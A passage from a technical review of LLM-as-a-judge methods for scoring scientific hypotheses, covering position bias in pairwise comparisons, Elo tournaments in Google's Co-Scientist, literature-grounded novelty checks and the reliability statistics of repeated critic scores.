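The simplest correction is to show the critic each pair twice, swapping the hypotheses the second time. Let d be the true difference in strength, bᵢ − bⱼ. The log odds that i wins are d + a when i comes first and d − a when j comes first. Their average is d, so the order term a cancels.

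A critic usually returns a verdict, not log odds, so researchers average the win rates from both orders. With an order term of 0.80, a hypothesis equal to its opponent wins 69% of the time in first position and 31% in second, which averages to 50%. A hypothesis with a lead of 1 wins 86% and 55%, averaging 70%. It would win 73% without an order effect, so averaging preserves the direction of the difference but slightly understates its size. For a single pair, researchers usually count a win only if the same hypothesis wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie.

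Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons, to 9,900 for all pairs of 100 hypotheses. Choosing the order of each pair at random requires no extra comparisons and balances the effect of position over many pairs, but position may still make any individual verdict wrong. The worst choice is to put the new system's hypothesis first every time, because the advantage of position would then look like higher quality.

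The rate at which critics change their verdict when the order of a pair is swapped ranges from about 9% to 76% across studies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies with rates of 25% to 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for a small Llama model. Newer models can be just as unstable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 56% of pairs in one set of long texts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight critics could also declare ties, and they were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average. The lowest rate, about 9%, comes from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies. In that study, scores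 calculated from each order separately correlated at 0.982, so order had little effect on the final ranking.

The order in which a critic sees two answers can affect its verdicts much more on some material than on others. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 13% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and on 38% in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. On one of the long-text datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, the model's figure was 79%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a slight preference for one position in MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdicts in 908 cases. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these, and the first both times in only one. A critic's order effect on chatbot answers is therefore a poor guide to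 its effect on hypotheses, and researchers need to measure it on the hypotheses themselves.

A fixed penalty for the first position wouldn't work either, because the direction of the effect varies. BioDisco's critic favoured the first hypothesis, while all three critics in *BayesJudge* tended to favour the second item.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal order effects. Norman and colleagues tested 21 critics for these effects, and Qwen 3 8B had the largest, with one position winning 69% of the time. Yet its judgments were almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

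Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a high rate of verdicts that change when the two texts swap order is less damaging than it looks. They had six models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and then did the same with student essays. Most of the changes occurred on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the school-text pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Because each pair was scored in both orders, Gemma's contradictory verdicts became ties, and its remaining verdicts were enough to recover much of the teachers' ranking.

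Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90, while overall consistency did so at only 0.56. This is reassuring for someone who wants a rough ranking of many hypotheses of mixed quality, but less so for someone who must choose among finalists, which are likely to be close in quality. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that a critic like Gemma can't distinguish between texts of similar quality.

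Direct scoring also has an order effect, since scores can depend on the order in which the rubric lists its levels. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies this effect and tests a remedy: scoring each item repeatedly with the levels in different orders, so that each level appears equally often in each position. This takes twice as many readings as there are levels, or eight per item for a 0 to 3 scale. Scoring 100 hypotheses then takes 800 readings, which is still far fewer than comparing all pairs would take, but the difference is smaller than with one reading per hypothesis.

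### Elo ratings in Google's Co-Scientist

Elo ratings, which were developed for chess, update after every match, so they suit a tournament that new hypotheses keep joining. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses them to rank debate strategies, gives the standard formula for the probability that i beats j:

1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, where a difference of 1 in b corresponds to about 174 points. On this scale, the order effect for novelty in the BioDisco test would be about 139 points.

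After a match, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K sets the size of the updates. An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one. If K is 32 and two hypotheses both start at 1200, the winner of their first match moves to 1216 and the loser to 1184.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's system uses these ratings. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. The critic receives two hypotheses with their written reviews and names the better one. It judges lower-ranked hypotheses in a single comparison. For top-ranked ones, it first writes out a debate between imaginary experts, usually lasting three to five turns. The system is more likely to match similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones.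 It also creates new versions of the top-ranked hypotheses, which enter the tournament alongside the originals.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether higher-rated answers are better by running the system on GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They grouped the answers by rating in steps of 50 points and found that higher-rated groups contained more correct answers. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. Higher-ranked answers to the same question were also more accurate on average, which is necessary if the ratings are to be used to choose between answers. This is good evidence that the ratings are related to correctness. But the questions have known answers, so the test doesn't show whether the ratings measure novelty or significance.

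Expert rankings give weaker support for the Elo ratings. For 11 research goals, the experts who had set the goals ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and Gottweis and colleagues say the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings. But random ranking would have given each model an average of about 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. Gottweis and colleagues also call for larger studies.

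Gottweis and colleagues also report that ratings, averaged over 203 research goals, rose as the system spent more time on a problem. Later hypotheses therefore tended to beat earlier ones in the critic's judgement. This doesn't show how good either group was, since a rating only measures how a hypothesis compares with its opponents.

The tournament had an order effect too. In a test on 2,000 matches with swapped positions, the single-comparison prompt favoured the second hypothesis when the critic was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debate prompt almost eliminated the effect. It was also better at picking the correct answer when both candidates had high ratings. But Co-Scientist holds debates only for top-ranked hypotheses, so the single-comparison prompt still influences which hypotheses reach a debate.

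Ke and colleagues criticise Elo ratings for not including an estimate of uncertainty. A rating of 1250 looks the same whether it comes from three matches or three hundred. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches. Suppose the two hypotheses from the earlier example meet again and the loser of the first match wins the second. Each now has one win, but the latest winner is about three points ahead because Elo awards more points for a slightly unexpected win. A Bradley-Terry model would rate them as equal.

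Researchers can save every verdict from the tournament and fit a Bradley-Terry model at the end, which estimates each hypothesis's strength with an uncertainty interval. If the intervals of the top five hypotheses overlap heavily, the tournament hasn't established which is best, and researchers can choose among them on other grounds. The intervals cover random variation in the verdicts but not biases such as a preference for long hypotheses.

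### Finer numbers from direct scoring

Another way to reduce ties is to extract more information from each direct score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text before it produces one. When a critic prints a 2, it may have been almost certain of the 2 or nearly as likely to print a 3. G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these probabilities to calculate a weighted average:

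score = Σ s × p(s)

The weighted score is the sum of s × p(s), where s is a level of the scale and p(s) is the probability of that level. Suppose a critic gives hypothesis A a 55% chance of a 2 and a 45% chance of a 3, and hypothesis B a 90% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 3. If the critic prints its most likely answer, both get a 2. The weighted scores are 2.45 for A and 2.10 for B, which breaks the tie without a pairwise comparison.

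The method needs access to the probabilities, which Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study don't supply. One can instead run the critic many times with some randomness and average the scores, but this takes more compute. Repeated runs can also help when the critic explains its reasoning before it gives a number. Once the critic has written that a hypothesis is "moderately novel", it may be almost certain to print a 2, even if another run would have produced a different explanation and a 3.

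Weighted scores can't separate hypotheses if the critic is nearly certain of the same level for all of them, for example if it gives each one a 99.9% chance of a 3 for relevance. The weighted average also hides how widely the critic's probabilities are spread across the levels. A hypothesis with equal chances of a 0 and a 3 scores 1.5, and so does one with equal chances of a 1 and a 2.

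## Giving the critic literature to judge novelty

A critic can judge novelty only against the work available to it, and a language model's training data stops at a cutoff date. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) gives a cutoff of June 2024 for GPT-4.1, the model Ke and colleagues used to compare versions of BioDisco. A critic built on GPT-4.1 has access to later work only through papers in its prompt or a search. It may also miss older work, by failing to match a hypothesis to a published idea that is worded differently.

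Researchers therefore need to specify which prior work a hypothesis's novelty is judged against. Local novelty is how far the hypothesis goes beyond a particular set of papers, such as ten returned by a search, while global novelty is how far it goes beyond everything in the field. Scientists usually care about global novelty, but a critic with ten abstracts has direct evidence only about local novelty.

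Suppose a hypothesis counts as novel if it differs from every paper in the set. Adding a paper can then change the correct verdict from "novel" to "not novel", but never the reverse, so a missing paper can only make a hypothesis look newer than it is.

### From a hypothesis to a verdict

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which searches for papers similar to a research idea and then labels the idea "novel" or "not novel". Afzal and colleagues built a longer procedure for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its peer reviews. Its three stages are reading the submission, finding related work and assessing novelty. Both systems extract the main claims, re-rank the search results and compare them with the idea before reaching a verdict.

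**Extracting the claims.** The Checker has GPT-4o turn the idea into search queries, which are keywords and possible paper titles. Afzal and colleagues' procedure extracts a submission's title, abstract, bibliography and the sentences that cite earlier work. An error at this step can distort the novelty score. If the queries for the GPR153 hypothesis left out YAP/TAZ, the search might return papers about the receptor but none about the pathway, and the score would be too high. If the extracted claim were too broad, such as "receptors affect blood vessels", hundreds of papers would seem to match and the score would be too low.

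The Checker sends its queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It also searches for passages of about 500 words that are similar to the full text of the idea, which helps when an earlier paper uses different keywords. Afzal and colleagues combine the papers found by five keyword queries with those in the submission's bibliography. They remove papers published after the submission. They also remove any with the same title, because a preprint of the submission would make it look like old work. Anyone who tests a critic on past hypotheses needs a similar date limit.

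The submission's bibliography strongly affected which papers were found. In a test on 100 submissions, keyword search alone shared only 32% of its top ten papers with the full procedure. Afzal and colleagues conclude that a submission's citations carry information that keywords miss. A generated hypothesis has no expert-compiled bibliography, so the same procedure would probably find less of the relevant work.

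**Re-ranking.** A search can return far more papers than a critic can compare carefully. Both procedures first find the papers closest to the idea using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model then re-orders those papers. The Checker's re-ranker ranks papers by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, and passes on the top ten. Afzal and colleagues keep the top 20. A paper that already contains the idea can't affect the Checker's verdict if it ranks eleventh or lower.

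The Checker gives a language model the idea, the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, and 15 examples labelled by experts. An idea counts as novel if it differs from all ten papers in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new area. This definition is generous, because a new way of evaluating an old method is enough. In Afzal and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4.1 lists the methods, results and novelty claims of each retrieved paper, summarises how the papers relate to one another, checks the submission's contributions against them, and writes a one-paragraph assessment.

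Wrongly matching an idea to earlier work lowers its novelty score. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an idea that combined two concepts. Without any papers, the critic called the idea novel, as the human reviewers had. When given papers that each presented one of the concepts, the critic dismissed the idea as a "direct combination of existing ingredients", although none of the papers contained the combination.

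Retrieved papers can also make the critic's verdict less accurate. In another of their cases, the critic correctly described an idea as a broad combination of known components. After it received related papers, it called the idea novel relative to them. Extra evidence should never make an idea seem more novel, but here the critic seems to have compared the idea only with the retrieved papers instead of drawing on its background knowledge.

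Shahid and colleagues tested how much the choice of papers matters. They took 58 ideas that were not novel, 45 of them from published papers on language processing, and varied how the Checker chose its ten papers:

| How the Checker chose its papers | Ideas correctly labelled "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 90% |
| Re-ranking by general relevance | 14% |
| Embeddings without re-ranking | 10% |
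| Passage search alone | 9% |
| Keyword search alone | 5% |

Re-ranking by general relevance selected, on average, eight of the same ten papers as the full procedure, yet accuracy fell from 90% to 14%. One or two missing papers were apparently enough to change most verdicts. But the test contained no novel ideas, so a checker that always answered "not novel" would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't show how often the full procedure rejects ideas that are new.

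### How well the checks perform

Two of the Checker's authors labelled the ideas used to test it. At first they chose among three categories and could draw on their general knowledge. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then used two categories and judged novelty only against the supplied papers, and agreement rose to 0.68. Their final labels therefore mostly describe local novelty.

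On 32 test ideas, with the same ten papers for every method, the Checker's prompt matched the experts' label 81% of the time, compared with 68% for a plain prompt. Prompts from two systems that generate research ideas, AI Researcher and AI Scientist, matched it 78% and 47% of the time, although AI Scientist reached no verdict on 18 ideas, which were counted as "not novel". Shahid and colleagues report that the Checker's agreement was about 13% higher than AI Researcher's, based on kappas of 0.59 and 0.52. The Checker got 26 ideas right and AI Researcher got 25. The Checker also had the advantage of examples labelled by the same two people who labelled the test ideas.

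Afzal and colleagues tested their procedure on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. The procedure's conclusion about novelty matched a human reviewer's in 75.3% of comparisons, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed with each other in 62.8%. For two systems that write full peer reviews, the conclusions matched the human reviewers' in 46.8% of comparisons (OpenReviewer) and 51.5% (DeepReviewer).

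These figures don't establish that the procedure judges novelty better than a reviewer does. GPT-4.1 wrote the procedure's assessments, turned the human reviewers' scattered comments into reference assessments, and decided whether the two matched, so it may have favoured its own way of describing novelty. Afzal and colleagues also designed the prompts using the same 182 papers. In a separate comparison, three doctoral students preferred the procedure's assessment to a human one 36% of the time and called it a tie 41% of the time, which suggests similar quality.

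Most of the improvement came from changing the prompt. With a simple prompt, the procedure matched reviewers' conclusions only 24.7% of the time. A prompt modelled on how reviewers argue, for example by checking the authors' claims independently, raised this to 71.5%. Adding the lists of methods and claims raised it to 76.0%. The summary of the field made almost no difference.

Most of the remaining errors were too positive. The procedure was more positive than the human reviewer in 16.3% of cases and more negative in 3.0%, compared with 6.7% and 15.0% for pairs of human reviewers. Failing to find relevant earlier papers would produce this pattern, but so would a bias in the critic against calling work unoriginal.

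Sternlicht and colleagues found less benefit from literature. They used ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers agreed about originality, and ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they assumed were less novel than the best papers. They scored single verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the critic's uses of the label that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the critic finds).

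In the test that included generated ideas, giving critics five related abstracts clearly improved macro-F1 for only one of six models, by 5 points. GPT-5.6-sol with unlimited web searches reached 78%, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. The cheapest plain prompt beat both the Idea Novelty Checker and AI Scientist by 8 to 29 points, although the prompt's wording could change verdicts considerably.

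The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Checker, since "novel" here meant original enough for a leading conference. An old method in a new application area could be novel by the Checker's definition and still fall short of that standard. Much of the relevant earlier work was probably in the models' training data, so the results are weaker evidence about hypotheses whose closest match appeared after training ended.

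### Existing work that passes as new

A model can reproduce a published idea in new words without the user noticing. Gupta and Pruthi studied this in 2025 by having annotators trace generated research documents back to earlier work. Shahid and colleagues report that AI Scientist judged micro-batching to be novel, although it is a well-established technique for training models on small groups of examples. They point out that keyword searches like AI Scientist's can miss papers that use other terms. Failed searches don't explain every case, since BioDisco had already found the paper that anticipated its GPR153 hypothesis.

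Small failure rates add up over the steps. Suppose the search finds the closest paper 90% of the time, re-ranking keeps it 90% of the time, and the critic recognises the overlap 90% of the time. The procedure catches 73% of already published hypotheses. If 30 of 100 candidates are already published, about eight will pass as new. A laboratory that picks the candidates rated most novel is likely to pick several of these eight, because the critic found no similar paper for them.

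Researchers can measure the problem by rewording hypotheses from published papers and counting how many the critic calls novel. When the critic calls one novel, they add its source paper to the prompt and ask again. A lower novelty score suggests that the search missed the paper. If the score stays the same, the critic probably failed to compare the hypothesis with the paper correctly. The test should also include hypotheses that were new as of a chosen cutoff date, to detect a critic that calls nothing novel.

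### Good reasons with poor scores

A critic may describe the overlap with earlier work correctly and still choose the wrong score. Schopf and Färber (2026) tested this in *Is this Idea Novel?* with RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers gave similar novelty scores, and converted the average score to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). A language model summarized each paper as a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. The critics received this summary and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers. These came from the original paper's citations, so the risk of a search missing relevant work was less of a concern than in the other tests.

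Seven models scored the 277 ideas in the test set. In the table, average error is the average distance in points between the model's score and the reviewers' score. The last column shows how closely the model's reasons matched the reviewers', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Average error | Match with reviewers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5% | 1.04 | 0.55 |
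| Llama-4-Scout | 13.0% | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 16.2% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The models mentioned 86% to 90% of the aspects that reviewers considered already known and 75% to 86% of those they considered new, and few of the models' arguments lacked support in the supplied texts. But their novelty scores were very poor. Choosing one of the five scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5%, higher than any of the seven models achieved. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 0.86, lower than any of theirs.

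The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly gave any idea a 1. Their long lists of arguments may partly explain this. Almost every idea has some new detail, and a critic that finds one can justify a 3 even when a reviewer would consider it trivial. The rubric doesn't define how much a difference must matter to count.

Newer models have improved only slightly. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* repeats the test with six set-ups of GPT-5.6. The best macro-F1 was 23.4%, but the average error was still 0.87 to 0.92, and rank correlations with the reviewers' scores were only 0.17 to 0.21. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) is another attempt to improve critics' novelty judgements.

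Some of the disagreement may come from the reference scores. The ICLR reviewers rated "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", so their scores mixed novelty with importance. The reviewers had also read the full papers, including the experiments, while the critics saw only a short summary. The comparison of reasons also has a weakness, because one language model combined the reviewers' comments into a single explanation and another judged how well the critics' reasons matched it.

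### Research questions that experts and critics rank differently

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studies research questions, which are easier to assess than full proposals because they don't commit to a method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer-science papers. Language models reconstructed the questions from each paper's contributions and the gaps it addressed in earlier work. Six models then read the same earlier work and wrote five questions each.

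Two critics, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored each question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. They were told to judge novelty only against the supplied background papers. They scored each question alone, and then scored the authors' question and a model's five questions side by side.

When the critics scored each question on its own, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the authors' question. Both critics gave GPT-5.5 the higher score in 27.2% of cases. When they compared the questions side by side, both preferred GPT-5.5's in 49.1% of cases, and ties became less common. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that comparison amplifies the preference for generated questions, but this was much clearer for Gemini than for DeepSeek. Gemini's preference for GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness rose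 from 44.5% to 79.3%, while DeepSeek's rose from 43.3% to 53.3%. On originality, DeepSeek's preference for GPT-5.5 fell slightly, from 56.7% to 51.4%.

These rates also come from comparing five GPT-5.5 questions with one from the authors. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, one of GPT-5.5's would come first 83% of the time, so Gemini's 79.3% doesn't mean that it preferred a typical generated question to the authors'.

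The comparison with human experts used 50 cases from language processing and machine learning. Two experts, who did not know where the questions came from, compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one for non-obviousness:

| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
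| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The result depends partly on who picked GPT-5.5's best question, which Sinhahajari and colleagues do not report. Their published examples suggest a critic did. In a case about speeding up text generation, the question shown to the experts was the one a critic had ranked highest among GPT-5.5's five. If critics picked the questions they scored highest, their later preference for those questions was partly a result of that selection. It would be fairer to choose one of the five at random or have a separate model choose.

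Selection doesn't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions, since a useful critic should have picked a strong competitor. But only one expert showed a clear preference. Expert 1 preferred the authors' question 39 times and GPT-5.5's seven times, a gap far too large to be chance, while Expert 2's split of 28 to 19 could easily be chance. The two gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, compared with about 49% expected if they had kept their overall preferences but judged each case independently.

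The authors' questions may also have had an advantage because a model reconstructed them from the finished papers, so some already contain the inventive step. In the text-generation case, the authors' question includes a specific way to introduce a controlled bias, while GPT-5.5 had only the earlier paper to work from. The experts also couldn't forget what they knew about the field, whereas the critics had instructions to ignore everything outside the background papers.

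Still, the experts' comments show that many generated questions are too narrow. One background paper described AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The authors' question asked how to use its kind of tree search to train language models to reason. GPT-5.5 asked what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under one particular rule. Both experts preferred the authors' question, but both critics preferred GPT-5.5's.

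Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the critics score how closely each question depended on its background paper, from 0 (not at all) to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even the least dependent of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17. So the critics could detect narrowness when asked about it directly, although they hadn't penalised it when scoring novelty. Embedding comparisons didn't reveal it, since the authors' questions were slightly closer in meaning to the background papers than the generated ones were.

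Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness closely tracks the experts' judgements of non-obviousness. Expert 1 preferred the question that the critics scored as less narrow in 72% to 76% of the 50 cases, but Expert 2 did so in only 46% to 50%. Always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 78% of the time and Expert 2 56% of the time, so the critics' narrowness scores did not help to predict which individual questions the experts would prefer.

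Some of the narrowness came from the instructions to the question-writing models, which required specific questions and prohibited themes from outside the supplied papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed these restrictions, Gemini's average for dependence on the background fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. But as a critic, Gemini scored the new questions lower, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. A system that used those scores to choose its prompt would go back to the one that produced narrower questions, so narrowness should have a separate entry in the rubric.

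### Testing local and global novelty separately

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* reports a more favourable result for critics. The three doctoral students who scored its 20 research ideas for quality also rated their local and global novelty, as did a GPT-5.6 critic. The students and the critic all received the eight papers that the idea-writing model had used, plus five recent papers from a web search. The critic's scores correlated with the students' average at 0.68 for local novelty and 0.50 for global novelty.

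This fits the expectation that local novelty is easier to judge, but 20 ideas are too few to show that the difference is real. The students also agreed with each other much less about global novelty, with their ratings correlating at 0.14 on average, compared with 0.42 for local novelty. Given this disagreement, even a perfect critic would be expected to correlate with the students' average rating at no more than about 0.58 on global novelty and 0.83 on local novelty. The critic's lower correlation on global novelty may therefore reflect the students' uncertainty more than any weakness in the critic.

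The same critic, with the same five-point rubric for local novelty, had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the reviewers' scores in RINoBench. The students and the critic had read the same papers for the same purpose, while the RINoBench reviewers drew on full submissions and their own knowledge of the field. Agreement with people who see the same evidence is a reasonable test of whether a critic can compare an idea with a few papers, but not of whether those were the right papers. A published novelty score should therefore come with the search date, the databases searched and the closest papers found.

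## Measuring whether the critic repeats itself

A critic that gives a hypothesis a 4 for novelty may give it a 3 on a second run. Rewording the rubric or switching models may move the score further. Researchers can measure each effect by scoring the same hypotheses many times and changing one thing at a time.

| Level | What changes | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Nothing | How widely a hypothesis's scores spread |
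| Reworded prompts | The wording, but not the intended meaning | How far its average score moves, and how often two hypotheses swap places |
| Other critics | The model | The same, for each pair of critics |

With 50 hypotheses, five runs, three wordings and three critics, each dimension gets 2,250 scores, or 45 per hypothesis. Averaging the five runs before comparing wordings or critics removes most of the random error from the comparison. Each dimension needs its own consistency figures. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studied whether critics agree with themselves, found that two models were consistent when scoring the coherence of summaries but very inconsistent when scoring fluency.

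### The intraclass correlation

The usual reliability statistic for repeated scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from stable differences between hypotheses. The scores in this table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
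| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The variance within a hypothesis averages 1.25, which estimates the random error in one score. The four means have a variance of 1.67, but about 1.25/3 = 0.42 of that is random error that remains after averaging three runs. Subtracting it leaves 1.25 for the stable differences between hypotheses. The ICC is therefore 1.25/(1.25 + 1.25) = 0.5. B ties for last place in run 1 and comes first in run 2, but comparing only the runs' average scores would miss this change because every run averages 2.5.

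Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models score pairs of good chatbot answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of the repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the models instead chose the better answer in each pair, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict on that pair. Some of these differences may be due to the order of the answers, which varied between runs. For about half the questions, 23.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, compared with 2.9% for the rest.

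An ICC depends on the hypotheses as well as the critic. Suppose the critic in the invented example scores a shortlist of similar hypotheses, whose stable differences have a variance of only 0.25. With the same random error, its ICC falls to 0.25/1.5, or 0.17. An ICC from a mixed set of hypotheses is therefore weak evidence of how well the critic can choose from a shortlist.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related mistake, which is to calculate KR-20, a reliability statistic for lists of yes-or-no items, from one critic's verdicts and take the result as that critic's reliability. The result mostly reflects the set of answers in the test. If a team got 0.52, for example, a critic that made no errors would produce the same value. Verdicts from one critic with one prompt can't show how much the choice of critic or prompt matters.

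### What averaging removes

Averaging several runs reduces random error. If one run has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k runs:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For r = 0.5 and five runs, the formula gives 5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83. In the invented scores, averaging five runs cuts the error variance from 1.25 to 0.25 and leaves the stable variance at 1.25, so the stable share of the total variance is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83. Two runs would give 0.67 and ten would give 0.91, so the first few extra runs help most.

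Majority votes improve in a similar way as runs are added. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took a majority vote over 3 runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

Random error also matters when researchers compare whole systems. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score samples of 200 items ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

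The formula assumes that errors are independent between runs. If a critic overrates hypothesis C by a point in every run because C is fluently written, the mean of five hundred runs will also be a point too high.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score each school essay three times. By a measure similar to the ICC, every model reached a reliability of 0.80 with one or two runs. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's averaged scores were further from the human scores than two trained raters' scores were from each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three runs per answer and reports the critics' self-consistency separately from their agreement with people.

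Some researchers set the critic's temperature to zero instead of averaging. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. If a 2 is only slightly more probable than a 3, the critic will then print a 2 every time. The scores agree even though the two probabilities are still close, and a small change of wording could turn the 2 into a 3. Sunkavalli found that the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero barely changed how harshly the models scored, moving their averages by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

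Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the spread either. Yagubyan found that 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still differed from the majority, probably because of small variations in how the provider's computers process requests.

### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the prompt can change a verdict even when it stays the same across repeated runs. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* measures sensitivity to wording separately from reliability, and finds that larger models are usually less sensitive when they score text.

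The most detailed evidence on scientific ideas comes from Sternlicht and colleagues, whose tests of literature search were described earlier. They needed ideas whose novelty was not seriously disputed, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 search the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for passages that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. An annotator agreed with the model's reading of 47 out of 50 passages. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its ratings were in the top tenth for its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel papers, each represented by an abstract with the experimental results removed.

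Sternlicht and colleagues made one set of pairs from these papers and a second set by pairing each novel paper with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check their assumption that the generated ideas were less novel, they had a computer science professor judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The professor preferred the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong.

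Six critics then chose the more novel idea in each pair. Every verdict combined six calls, three with the ideas in each order, and an even split counted as a tie. The reference prompt included a definition of novelty and an instruction not to reward trivial combinations of existing methods. The table shows how often two of the critics were right under this prompt and five alternatives, with ties counted as errors.

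| Prompt | GPT-5.4, human ideas only | GPT-5.4, human and generated | Opus 4.6, human ideas only | Opus 4.6, human and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 83% | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| Definition without the warnings | 81% | 68% | 81% | 81% |
| No definition | 82% | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | 83% | 94% | 79% | 100% |
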